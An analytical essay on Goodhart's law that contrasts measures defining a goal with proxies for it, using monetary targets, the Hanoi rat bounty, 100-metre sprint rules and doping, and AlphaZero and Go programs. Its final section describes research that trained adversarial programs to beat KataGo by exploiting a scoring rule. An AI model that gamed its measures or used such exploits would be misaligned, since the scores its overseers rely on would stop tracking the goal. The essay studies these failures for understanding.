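# Constitutive measures and evidential proxies in the debate over Goodhart's law

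## Measures that define a goal and measures that indicate it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or machines optimise for it. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people now apply it to school tests, citation counts, company bonuses and the training of AI systems. Some measures look far less vulnerable to it than others. Checkmate defines winning at chess, because under the rules a player who gives checkmate has won. Being a queen up is only evidence that a player will win, since the player with the extra queen usually wins but can still allow stalemate or overlook a mating threat.

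A constitutive measure determines, by definition or rule, whether or how far someone has reached a goal, as checkmate does in chess. An evidential proxy ("proxy" or "indicator" for short), such as being a queen ahead, is evidence of the goal but does not define it. The terms "constitutive" and "evidential" come from philosophy; writers on Goodhart's law mostly use "measure", "metric" and "proxy".

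The difference matters when a measure is optimised, which means searching among options for those that score highest on it. More search is stronger optimisation. A chess program that searches hard enough for ways to win material will find positions in which it is far ahead on material but about to lose. Searching for checkmate carries no such risk, because checkmate is by definition a win. This example does not show that every measure that holds up under heavy optimisation works like checkmate. Checking that generalisation takes care, starting with establishing what Goodhart's law claims.

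### Goodhart's wording and Strathern's

In the early 1970s central banks, including the Bank of England, began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank, describes what happened in *Goodhart's law* (2018). The money in an economy can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust could explain some of this, but the breakdowns looked worst for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He writes that he meant this as a throwaway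 joke and based it on only limited observation.

Most people know the law in the form given by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the 2.1, the upper-second degree class. The more a 2.1 is expected of students, the less it distinguishes between them.

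Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences differ in scope. Goodhart's applies only to indicators, because a statistical regularity holds between two different things that have been observed together, such as a monetary total and the price level. The link between checkmate and winning is not a regularity of this kind, because the rules of chess define checkmate as a win. Strathern's sentence covers any measure, although her own example is an indicator. Taken literally, it is false of checkmate, which remains a perfect measure of having won even though every chess player targets it.

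The writer Dan Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that targeting a measure does not always spoil it. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, he points out, and this does not make the temperature a worse measure of what the thermostat controls. Similarly, in a campaign to eliminate smallpox, the number of infections is a very good measure of success whether or not it is targeted. In a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies adds that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting, so Goodhart can hardly have believed that targets spoil measures in general.

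### How indicators fail

The usual classification of the ways an indicator can fail comes from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms.

Noise in a proxy is enough to cause regressional Goodhart, because selecting on the proxy selects for both the goal and the proxy's error. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of height and basketball skill. The two are correlated, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, an option that scores ten points above average on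 the proxy is, on average, only five points above average on the goal.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measure leads to conditions unlike those in which people observed its relationship to the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the relationship between measured speed and storm damage changes when the damage is greatest.

In causal Goodhart, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the scores without improving students' learning.

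In adversarial Goodhart, other people or agents with their own aims exploit the proxy. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) opens with a well-documented case. In 1902 the French administration of Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails. People handed in thousands of tails. Soon live rats without tails were seen in the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents were farming rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the farmers released their rats.

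John and colleagues also name two conditions for this to happen. First, someone (they say "the regulator") must reward or select on the basis of the proxy, so that raising it has consequences. Second, the system must be complex enough to offer many causal routes to the proxy that partly bypass the goal, as breeding rats did. The officials could hardly have paid for the goal directly, since a continuous census of rats was not feasible, and even with a perfect census they would not have known which catcher to pay.

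When both conditions hold, a proxy comes under pressure but does not necessarily fail. If everyone finds the same trick for raising a score, the regulator may raise the required score, and the proxy can remain informative even as scores inflate. Some biological signals may be impossible to fake because the quality they indicate directly causes them. Such signals would count against the generalisation, because they are still evidence of something other than themselves.

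### Shortfall and reversal

"Failure" covers two different outcomes. In a shortfall, the goal still improves as the proxy rises, but by less than the proxy indicates, as when a basketball scout selects on height. In a reversal, the goal gets worse as optimisation continues, as eventually happened with the rat bounty.

The philosopher Neth illustrates this with a numerical example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose that only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, and that the true value of a world is x + y. Resources are limited so that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, which means each further unit of either good takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises happiness alone, because beauty is hard to measure, ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. This is a clear loss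 if the world began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

The slight gain hides a larger rise followed by a fall. If the optimiser leaves beauty alone while resources last, happiness first rises from 2 to 4 and the total from 4 to 6. The optimiser then gives up two units of beauty for a final quarter-unit of happiness, which lowers the total to 4.25. Someone who compared only the start with the finish would see a modest success and miss that stopping earlier would have been far better.

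Neth distinguishes two ways to measure the loss: "ideal" proxy loss compares the result with the best attainable state, and "actual" proxy loss compares it with the starting point. Both compare end points. Shortfall and reversal describe what happens as optimisation proceeds, which is usually what matters for claims about escaping Goodhart's law, because those claims are about what more optimisation would do.

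Optimisation is Goodhart-free in the weak sense if it produces no reversal, and in the strict sense if it produces no shortfall either. The model with normally distributed noise is Goodhart-free only in the weak sense, because the expected goal keeps rising but at half the rate of the score. With a different noise distribution, in which huge errors are common enough, the expected goal can stop rising.

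### The identity argument

The case for thinking that constitutive measures escape is short.

1. For any option s, let M(s) be its score on the measure and G(s) the degree to which it meets the goal. The gap between them is E(s) = M(s) − G(s).
2. An optimiser that ranks options by M is ranking them by G + E. A larger gap raises an option's rank exactly as much as more of the goal does.
3. If the measure is the goal, M(s) and G(s) are one and the same number for every option, including those that nobody has tried yet. The gap is always zero.
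4. The option with the highest score is therefore the option that best meets the goal, and any rise in the score is an equal rise in the goal, however strong the optimisation.

Optimising a measure that defines the goal is therefore Goodhart-free in the strict sense, because none of the four mechanisms can operate. There is no noise for selection to pick up. The relationship between measure and goal does not change at extreme values, because an identity holds everywhere. Nobody can intervene on the measure without also changing the goal, and an adversary who raises the measure also advances the goal. In the terms of John and colleagues, no route to the proxy bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard one of the mechanisms as unavoidable, but only for what they call an inexact metric.

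Step 4 requires only that the gap be zero for options within the optimiser's reach, which is a weaker condition than identity. Two measures are coextensive if they agree in every situation the optimiser can reach, even if they measure different things. A coextensive indicator would satisfy Step 4 as well as a definition would, as long as the optimiser's reach does not grow. Identity is sufficient for strict freedom from Goodhart effects, but nothing so far shows that it is necessary.

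The argument may also not establish anything. If Goodhart's law concerns the relation between a goal and something that stands in for it, then checkmate falls outside the law and is not an exception to it. Davies takes this view. He argues that outputs and inputs, which a manager cares about directly, are not statistical regularities and don't stand in for anything, so nobody can game them. He would describe "teaching to the test" as failing to test the right thing.

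The objection is right about classification, at least by Goodhart's own words, and "escape" is a loose description of what checkmate does. But the distinction is still useful, because nothing about a measure itself shows whether it defines the goal or only indicates it. Suppose a company has optimized some number for years and been happy with the results. The number may be what the company wanted, or it may be an indicator that what the company wanted has kept pace with so far. The good record alone doesn't guarantee that optimizing ten times harder would be fine, as it would be if the number were the goal itself.

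Another danger is exempting a measure from Goodhart's law simply by declaring it to be the goal. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict who takes drugs shows a preference for taking them. By that definition, the brain's reward signals can never mislead people about what they want, since what they want is whatever they choose. John and colleagues, who treat addiction as a case of proxy failure, observe that this approach rules out failure by assumption. If the addict had another goal, such as staying healthy, setting the measure equal to the goal (M = G) doesn't remove that other goal or stop the drug from defeating it.

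### Where definitions get their authority

What entitles anyone to write M = G, then? In games the rules do, and philosophers have given a fairly clear account of how.

John Rawls, in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), contrasted rules that summarise past decisions with rules that define a practice. A summary rule is a rule of thumb, and a sensible person drops it when the case in hand is unusual. "Win the queen if you can", for example, condenses experience of how chess games tend to go. The rules of baseball define a practice. Nobody can steal a base or strike out outside a game of baseball, because the rules come before those acts and make them possible. In Rawls's example, if a batter who knew that the rules allow three strikes argued that four would be better overall on this occasion, we would assume that he was joking.

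The familiar terms for this idea come from John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969). Regulative rules govern something people would do anyway, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern, and they typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Checkmate is one of his examples. An attack on the king that no legal move can answer counts as checkmate only in the context of chess.

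For measures outside games, the more useful source is Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933–34. He distinguishes the criterion of a thing, which defines it, from its symptoms, which experience has shown to accompany the criterion in some way. If medicine uses "angina" to mean an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus in a patient's blood is the criterion, and an inflamed throat is a symptom. Criteria correspond to constitutive measures and symptoms to evidential ones. But Wittgenstein adds that doctors asked which phenomenon is the criterion and which are the symptoms could often answer only by deciding on the spot. People can use a word perfectly well for years without having settled what defines it. The rules of chess prevent this, but health, learning and intelligence have no such rules, so it may not yet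 be settled whether some of their measures define the goal or indicate it.

### Two tests

Two practical tests help to place a measure. The description test asks whether one can describe a top score with the goal unmet, without changing the rules. For an examination this is easy: a pupil has memorised the answers and understands none of them. For checkmate it is impossible. One can imagine a game in which the checkmated player wins, but that game is not chess, which is why the test has to hold the rules fixed. (G. E. Moore's "open question" about goodness looks for a gap in a similar way.)

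The correction test is to see which one people correct when a score conflicts with their considered judgement. In chess, if White gives checkmate, White wins, even if all the spectators agree that Black played better and deserved to win. But when an able pupil does badly in an exam, her teachers are likely to say that the exam missed something, and they may set her another one.

Neither test is foolproof. If someone can convincingly describe a top score with the goal unmet, the measure is an indicator, but failing to think of such a case proves little unless a rule makes it impossible. The officials in Hanoi presumably did not picture rat farms when they set the bounty. The correction test can also mislead. Manheim discusses "surrogation", in which managers forget that their measures are imperfect and treat them as identical to the goals. Such managers will trust the number whenever it conflicts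 with someone's judgement, which makes it look constitutive. But if asked whether the firm could hit every target and still go bankrupt, most of them would probably say yes. The correction test therefore has to specify *considered* judgement, and it is better to apply both tests than either alone.

### Purpose, defined goal and recorded result

Both tests also work only if everyone means the same thing by "the goal", and often they don't. Three things need separate names: the purpose (why people value an activity), the defined goal (what counts as success under its rules) and the recorded result (what the instrument, official or program registers). A measure can be constitutive of the defined goal but only indicate the purpose. The recorded result is normally only evidence of whether anyone has met the defined goal.

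Chess shows how the result under the rules, the recorded result and the purpose of the game can each differ from the others. If two players fix a game for money, the checkmate is real and the tournament table reports it correctly, but the spectators have not seen a real contest. In another game, the play is honest and the checkmate valid, but the arbiter records the wrong player as the winner. In a school chess club that exists to encourage beginners, the bell rings while a child has an overwhelming position, and the teacher writes down a win. That record serves the club's purpose, although nobody had won under the rules.

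Checkmate remains constitutive of winning in all of these stories. The identity argument holds for the defined goal but doesn't cover the record of it or the purpose behind it, so Goodhart's law can still apply to either. An optimiser whose reward depends on the record has an incentive to alter the record. One that faithfully pursues the defined goal may still undermine the purpose that led people to define it. Rawls's essay allows for this second possibility because it distinguishes justifying a move within a practice from justifying the practice itself. In baseball, for example, a league can change the three-strike rule even though a batter cannot argue for a fourth strike during a game.

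The same distinction shows where Davies claims too much. The number of smallpox cases may well be immune to gaming, but a health service never has that number, as a reader replied under his post. It has only the number of cases detected or reported, and it can lower detected cases by testing fewer people and reported cases by frightening the people who report them. The distinction also applies to inflation, his other example of an output. If a government defines its central bank's task as achieving a certain rate of consumer price inflation, that rate determines whether the bank has fulfilled its mandate. But statisticians produce the published figure, and someone commented under the post that there would be obvious problems if the bank compiled it. The target was presumably set for the sake of a healthy economy, which is not the same thing as low inflation.

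Goodhart also warns in *Goodhart's law* that authorities often want to show that they have met their targets, and may hold back when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the outcome. The regulator and the regulated then both benefit from a record that looks good, and neither has a reason to check it against the goal.

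## The 100-metre sprint

Sprinters pursue two goals, winning races and setting records, and only the record depends on the clock. This complicates what looks like the plainest case of a measure that defines its goal, in which everyone runs 100 metres and the lowest time is best.

### Winning and setting a record

In the men's final at the Paris Olympics in August 2024, Noah Lyles of the United States and Kishane Thompson of Jamaica both finished in 9.79 seconds. World Athletics (2024), the sport's governing body, reported that Lyles won by five thousandths of a second. ABC News' *Noah Lyles wins a historically close Olympic 100-meter sprint* gives the unrounded times as 9.784 and 9.789, and the rules round every time up to the next hundredth. Lyles thought Thompson had beaten him, according to Rediff (2024).

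Judges decide the finishing order from a photo-finish image. The camera photographs only a thin slice of the track along the finish line, at least a thousand times a second. The judges compare when each runner's torso reaches the line and ignore heads, arms and legs. EssentiallySports reported that Thompson's feet crossed first, but Lyles won because his torso crossed before Thompson's.

Officials can decide who won a sprint without timing the race. At the 1932 Olympics, where they used hand-held watches, Eddie Tolan beat Ralph Metcalfe by about five centimetres. According to the equipment seller SimpliFaster, the three watches on Tolan showed 10.3, 10.3 and 10.4 seconds and all three on Metcalfe showed 10.3, so the times alone would have put Metcalfe slightly ahead.

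Rediff adds that Thompson would have won in Paris if the race had been 99 metres long. He probably would have, but this doesn't matter. Although the distance is arbitrary, once the rules set it at 100 metres, leading at 99 is only evidence that a runner will win, like being a queen up in chess.

A record compares runners who may never have raced each other, so it needs a time and some assurance that conditions were similar. Canadian Running explains that if the tailwind is above 2.0 metres per second, the result still counts for places at that meeting but not for records.

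### What makes a time count

World Athletics sets out the conditions in its *Book of Rules*, and last modified the competition and technical rules on 1 July 2026. Some conditions keep the instruments accurate, which protects the recorded result. Others narrow the defined goal, usually to serve the purpose behind it.

A sprinter's time is defined as the interval between the starter's signal and the moment the runner's torso reaches the near edge of the finish line, so it includes the reaction to the gun. Lyles took 0.178 seconds to react in Paris, which leaves about 9.61 seconds of running. In *How Fast Can Usain Bolt Run?*, the mathematician John Barrow asked how Bolt could improve his world record significantly without running any faster. One answer is a quicker start, since Bolt took 0.146 seconds to react when he ran 9.58 in Berlin in 2009, and the fastest legal reaction would have saved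 him almost five hundredths of a second.

The federation also requires the starting signal to trigger the clock automatically, because people with stopwatches react late to the gun but see the finish coming, which typically makes their times about a quarter of a second too short. Since 1977 the federation has accepted only automatic times for world records in the sprints.

The false-start rule is part of the defined goal, because a runner has to wait for the gun. Officials cannot observe waiting directly, so sensors in the starting blocks register when each runner begins to push. A push less than 0.100 seconds after the gun counts as a false start, on the assumption that nobody can hear a sound and respond to it that quickly. Matthew Pain and Angela Hibbs challenged this assumption in *Sprint starts and the minimum auditory reaction time* (2007), finding that some sprinters could react in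 under 0.085 seconds. At the 2022 world championships, officials disqualified the hurdler Devon Allen for a reaction time of 0.099 seconds. He may well have waited for the gun, but officials apply the threshold as if it defined a false start, although it began as evidence of anticipation.

The wind limit is part of what defines a record. A gauge beside the track averages the wind for ten seconds from the start, and a time run with a tailwind above 2.0 metres per second cannot count as a record. The limit is needed for comparing times from different races, but hardly for deciding the order of finish, since everyone in a race gets roughly the same wind. Rethinking Athletics (2014) quotes a critic who asked why 2.01 should be illegal and 2.0 legal. The rule has to set the limit somewhere, and nothing in physics makes 2.0 special.

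Rules on shoes protect the purpose of the contest. The clock would still accurately time a sprinter in spring-loaded shoes, but spectators and rivals want to compare runners, and too much help from equipment would spoil the comparison. Coach Athletics' *Rule and Regulation Updates for Coaches* (2025), a summary for Australian coaches, states that the specifications that came into force in November 2024 limit the sole of a track spike to 20 millimetres. When World Athletics revised an earlier version, it cited certainty for athletes and the integrity of elite competition as its reasons, according to ANI's *World Athletics amends rules governing shoe technology, Olympic qualification system* (2020).

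Anti-doping rules serve the same purpose and are also meant to protect athletes' health. They work by changing the defined goal. An athlete who breaks them forfeits the result, and the federation does not ratify a world record without a doping test. The test is an instrument, like the wind gauge, and can miss doping.

### Florence Griffith-Joyner's 10.49 seconds

On 16 July 1988, in a quarter-final at the United States Olympic trials in Indianapolis, Florence Griffith-Joyner ran 100 metres in 10.49 seconds. The previous women's record was 10.76. The Los Angeles Times (1988) noted that the record had fallen by only 0.12 seconds in the eleven years before that race. The dispute was about the wind gauge, not the time. The gauge registered 0.0 metres per second while flags flapped hard on top of the stadium. According to Canadian Running, gauge readings for most of the other heats and quarter-finals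 that day ranged from 2.7 to about 5 metres per second.

Wind can drop suddenly, so a single calm reading on a gusty day proves little. Nicholas Linthorne, a physicist then at the University of Western Australia, found a better test by plotting top sprinters' times against the wind readings for their races. According to the 1994 article *Flo Jo*, every race he analysed fitted one mathematical relationship except the first two women's quarter-finals in Indianapolis, both with readings of 0.0. A summary of his analysis in the forum thread *Can a human be able to run 100m* puts the true tailwind in the record race between 5.0 and 7.0 metres per second.

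The estimate is persuasive because all the runners in the race were too fast for still air. If Griffith-Joyner had just run exceptionally well, only her time should have stood out. The estimate is still an inference from running times, since nobody measured that wind, and such a method can be expected to give a wide range. Linthorne had earlier estimated that a tailwind of 2 metres per second saves an elite woman about 0.12 seconds. Drag depends on the square of the runner's speed through the air, so a tailwind of 5 metres per second would save roughly a quarter of a second, nearly the whole margin by which she beat the old record.

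The federation has never withdrawn the record. Officials had an approved instrument, a wind reading within the limit and no proof of a fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Griffith-Joyner’s Times Sunday Make Record Look Better* (1988) reported that Omega, the Swiss company that supplied the equipment, kept insisting that everything was in order, and that no track official doubted its technicians. The statistical case against the reading came years after ratification. Since 1997 the annual of the Association of Track and Field Statisticians has listed the run as "probably strongly wind assisted, but recognised as a world record".

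### Is a stopwatch only a proxy for time?

One could take the Indianapolis gauge as proof that constitutive measures exist only in pure mathematics and board games. Every instrument reading is caused by the thing it measures, and that causal link can fail. A clock, for example, registers electrical pulses that normally track elapsed time. On this view, even a stopwatch is only a proxy for time, and the sprint is as exposed to Goodhart's law as anything else.

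The premise is true, but the reading on the clock is evidence of the elapsed time, which defines how fast someone ran. The statisticians' odd entry for Griffith-Joyner makes sense only if "the record" can mean either the mark that the federation recognises or the fastest run that actually met the conditions.

The official reading decides whether a time counts as a record, but it can still be wrong about the wind. H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about games in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that an official scorer's ruling is final but not infallible, because the scorer is trying to apply a rule and can apply it wrongly even when nobody may overturn the decision. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, people would be playing a different game. Likewise, people in athletics argue about the true wind in 1988, and Linthorne's analysis is relevant, because the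 rule is about the wind rather than what a gauge displays.

An imperfect reading does more damage when optimisation can widen the gap between the reading and the truth. A sprinter who trains harder lowers her recorded time almost entirely by finishing sooner, because the clock's error is tiny and doesn't grow with her effort. With rat tails in Hanoi, by contrast, extra effort went into breeding rats.

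Record lists are more vulnerable than races, though. A world record is the best of many thousands of marks, so selecting it favours lucky errors (regressional Goodhart again). Linthorne found two anomalous races, and it is no great coincidence that one of them produced the world record. A faulty gauge would have gone unnoticed in an ordinary heat, but this one put a mark by the fastest woman in the world at the top of the list. Rethinking Athletics raises a similar suspicion about Bob Beamon's 8.90-metre long jump of 1968, for which the official wind was exactly 2.0 metres per second, though the evidence is only forum discussion and a small flag in a video.

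### Why a cheat does not win

A runner who reached the finish line first by riding a bicycle or starting early would not have won the race. The best-known explanation of why comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and his full definition has three main parts.

A game has what Suits called a prelusory goal (from the Latin for "play"), which can be described without mentioning the game's rules. In a sprint, the goal is to reach the line first. The rules forbid some of the more efficient ways of doing this. Players accept the rules because doing so makes the activity possible, an outlook Suits called the lusory attitude. Sprinters accept the ban on bicycles, for example, because without it there would be no sprint.

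Winning therefore means reaching the prelusory goal by permitted means. Being first to the line is only an indicator of having won, though usually an excellent one, because the measure that defines winning also includes how the runner got there.

Suits argues that a person can win a game only by playing it, and can play it only by keeping its rules. A cheat breaks the rules, so she isn't really playing and can't really win, even if she crosses the line first and gets the medal.

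Craig Lehman objected in "Can Cheaters Play the Game?" (1981) that this doesn't fit how people talk about sport. The baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry was notorious for illegally doctoring the ball, but fans still went to see him play baseball, and the league counted his victories. It would be strange to tell the fans that no game had taken place. Suits's second premise also looks too strong, since players break minor rules all the time without ceasing to play.

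A defender of Suits can give up that premise as stated and keep most of the conclusion. Not every rule is a condition of winning, and a sport's rulebook often marks which ones are. A sprinter who steps out of her lane on the straight keeps her result if she gains nothing and obstructs no one, but one who leaves before the gun loses hers. The league's tables for Perry are recorded results, and they can stand for the same reason that 10.49 stands. The defender does have to treat "he won by cheating" as loose talk, although it is ordinary English. But Lehman's fans would presumably also have agreed that an umpire who caught Perry was right to throw him out.

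### Doping and the clock

In September 1988, Ben Johnson of Canada ran the Olympic final in Seoul in 9.79 seconds, the same time that Lyles ran in Paris 36 years later. The timing was accurate, but three days later officials disqualified Johnson for using the steroid stanozolol, and the gold medal went to Carl Lewis, who had run 9.92.

This makes doping unlike the usual ways of gaming a measure. A teacher who alters the register produces high marks without the learning, but Johnson produced a fast time by running fast, though he broke a condition of the contest. Under the rules, a faster doped run is no closer to winning than a slower one, so doping is not a counterexample to the identity argument.

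In the sprint, Goodhart's law applies to the drug test. A negative test is only evidence that an athlete is clean, and athletes and their suppliers look for ways to pass while doping. Around 2000 the American chemist Patrick Arnold produced THG, a steroid that standard tests could not then detect. The sprinter Tim Montgomery, a customer of the laboratory that distributed it, set a world record of 9.78 in 2002, which officials later annulled. Those who run the tests can also have reasons to overlook violations, as Goodhart warned of regulators in general. In 2020 a Paris court convicted Lamine Diack, a former president of the athletics federation, of corruption for helping to cover up Russian doping cases.

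Performance aids that no rule yet forbids are a harder case. A sprinter who wore an unusually helpful shoe before the federation restricted it broke no rule, so her wins in it were real. If there was a gap, it was between the defined goal and its purpose. The federation usually responds by changing the definition. Lengvoji.lt's *World Athletics Council Decisions* (2026) reports that the federation's council altered the footwear rules again in March 2026. The sprint's long resistance to gaming therefore depends both on its definition and on officials who watch what athletes and manufacturers find and rewrite the rules when they dislike it.

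### What a sprint time does not define

A coach choosing a relay team cares how fast her runners will be next month, so for her a time is an evidential proxy. The Seattle Times' *Calculations dash some track records* (2000) reports that Maurice Greene won that year's United States trials in 10.01 seconds, running into a headwind of 1.7 metres per second. A model built by the physicist Jonas Mureika estimated that he would have run 9.91 in still air at sea level. A coach who picked by raw times could pass over Greene for a slower runner who had the wind behind him. Even a corrected time combines reaction, acceleration, top speed and endurance, so it doesn't show, for example, that Lyles was in eighth place 30 metres into the Paris final he won.

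A sprinter's time defines health even less. The physician Bob Goldman reported in the 1980s that about half the elite athletes he asked would take a drug that guaranteed them an Olympic gold medal but killed them within five years. In *Would they dope?* (2013), James Connor, Jules Woolf and Jason Mazanov asked 212 track and field athletes a version of the question, and only two said yes. Goldman's figure may have been far too high, or attitudes may have changed. Either way, an athlete who took Goldman's bargain would get better results while the drug destroyed her health, and every one of her times could be accurate.

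## The win condition in Go and chess

The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so winning is a constitutive measure. Programs that play these games optimise it far harder than any athlete could, because they learn from millions of games and examine thousands of positions before each move, while a sprinter can try only so many techniques in a career. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and capture stones by surrounding them. The player whose stones and territory cover more of the board at the end wins. White gets a few extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second.

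### How AlphaZero learns from results

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, without human games to copy or maxims such as "a rook is worth five pawns" (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). During training, it received a score only at the end of each game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

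One number per game is not much to learn from, since it doesn't reveal which of perhaps eighty moves was the mistake. AlphaZero therefore needs some way to judge unfinished games. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a value, v, which estimates the final result. Before choosing a move, the program uses the network in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

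1. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of play through positions it has already examined. It favours moves with a high average value, moves that the network rates as probable and moves that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the value. If the game is over at that point, the actual result takes the place of the estimate.
3. It updates the average value of every move on the path and starts again from the top.

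After a set number of these simulations, AlphaZero plays a move that it has explored heavily. The same program plays both sides, which is why the method is called self-play. Once the game has ended with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the estimates for all the positions in the game towards the actual result. The other term pulls the network's move probabilities, p, towards π, the proportions in which the search explored the moves. A better network then guides a better search, and the better search produces better games to learn from.

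In this process, the program uses the win condition only to determine the result z at the end of each training game and to score any finished games that the search reaches. Everywhere else it relies on v, an estimate.

The designers also had to decide how much a draw is worth, which the rules of chess leave open. AlphaZero scores a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss, as tournaments usually do. A player who must win the last round to take the title would value a draw less.

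### Counting material

For decades chess programs judged positions by hand-made indicators. The most familiar is the material count, which in its textbook form gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Silver and colleagues describe how Stockfish, the leading engine of 2016, computed a weighted sum of material and other features such as king safety, pawn structure and the mobility of the pieces. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, one side is nine points ahead but about to lose its own queen, so Stockfish played out the captures before computing the sum.

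These features are all evidential proxies, but programs built on them beat the human world champion in 1997 and kept improving for twenty years. They avoided the failure Goodhart's law describes because no strong engine maximises material for its own sake. If the search finds a forced mate, that overrides the material count. The programmers also kept checking the features against results. Stockfish's volunteers test proposed changes in thousands of games and generally keep a change only if the new version does at least as well as the old one.

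AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 100-game match it then won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat Elmo, the leading shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws. Critics complained that the match handicapped Stockfish by giving it only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute per move. The match also could not isolate the effect of learning from results instead of using hand-made indicators, because the two programs differed in their search and hardware too. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the method was general, whereas all earlier strong chess and shogi programs had relied on heuristics specific to their game. However, each trained network was specific to its game, so one trained for chess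 cannot play Go well.

Stockfish is again the leading chess engine. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it won the final of the main engine championship by 59 points to 41 in early 2026, its twelfth season title in a row. In most of the earlier finals it beat Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. But since 2020 Stockfish's developers have replaced its hand-written evaluation, which counted material, with a small neural network, while keeping their own style of search.

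### Winning by half a point

Komi in Go is usually 6.5 or 7.5 points. The half point prevents ties and makes half a point the smallest possible margin of victory. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, won by that margin surprisingly often, sometimes after being further ahead.

AlphaGo's small winning margins are partly the result of giving up points for safety. Suppose one move wins by a single point for certain, while another has a 60% chance of winning by 30 points and a 40% chance of losing by 10. The risky move has an expected margin of 14 points, but a program that maximises its chance of winning will choose the certain win. The rest of the explanation is that AlphaGo can also give up points without making its win any safer. Late in a game that it is certain to win, a move that gives away two points still wins, and nothing in its training distinguishes that move from one that keeps them.

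Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, tested what happens when a program learns from the margin of victory instead of from wins and losses. They moved Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo's successor, to a 9×9 board and trained it to predict the final difference in points. After 1.4 million games of self-play it had stopped improving, and it was clearly weaker than comparable programs trained on wins. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors. Several times it could have won narrowly from a balanced position but tried for a bigger win and lost.

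This looks like the risky move in the example above, but the experiment doesn't prove that aiming for a high score caused it. A single point can change who wins, which may make the margin harder to learn from, and the team did only one training run, on a small board. They also kept a new network only if it won at least 55% of its games against the previous best, so they were still selecting for wins while training for points.

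Some of the same researchers had already found a better way to get high scores. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained a 9×9 program on wins and losses alone, but had it estimate how its chance of winning would change if it received x extra points. They modelled that chance as an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−β(α + x))). Taking away α points makes the game even, so α estimates the margin, and β measures how strongly each point affects the chance of winning. A user can have the program play as if it had to overcome an imaginary deduction, which pushes it towards larger margins. The program reached superhuman strength, made fewer wasteful moves and beat a professional-level player despite a penalty of six additional points.

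Someone who wants to win at Go wants exactly what the win condition measures, so AlphaGo's half-point victories are complete successes for that person. But a win is only an indicator of good play for a student who wants to see the best endgame move or a spectator who enjoys a crushing score. A sloppy finish doesn't change the result of a game, though it might well lead a student to choose another program to learn from.

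### How researchers beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. Each adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. During a game, it could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

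The first adversary's wins against KataGo depended on a scoring rule. When two people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning certain to be captured, and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, count the board more or less as it stands. The adversary took one corner and left a few dead stones scattered in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were won. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for the territory where those stones remained. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

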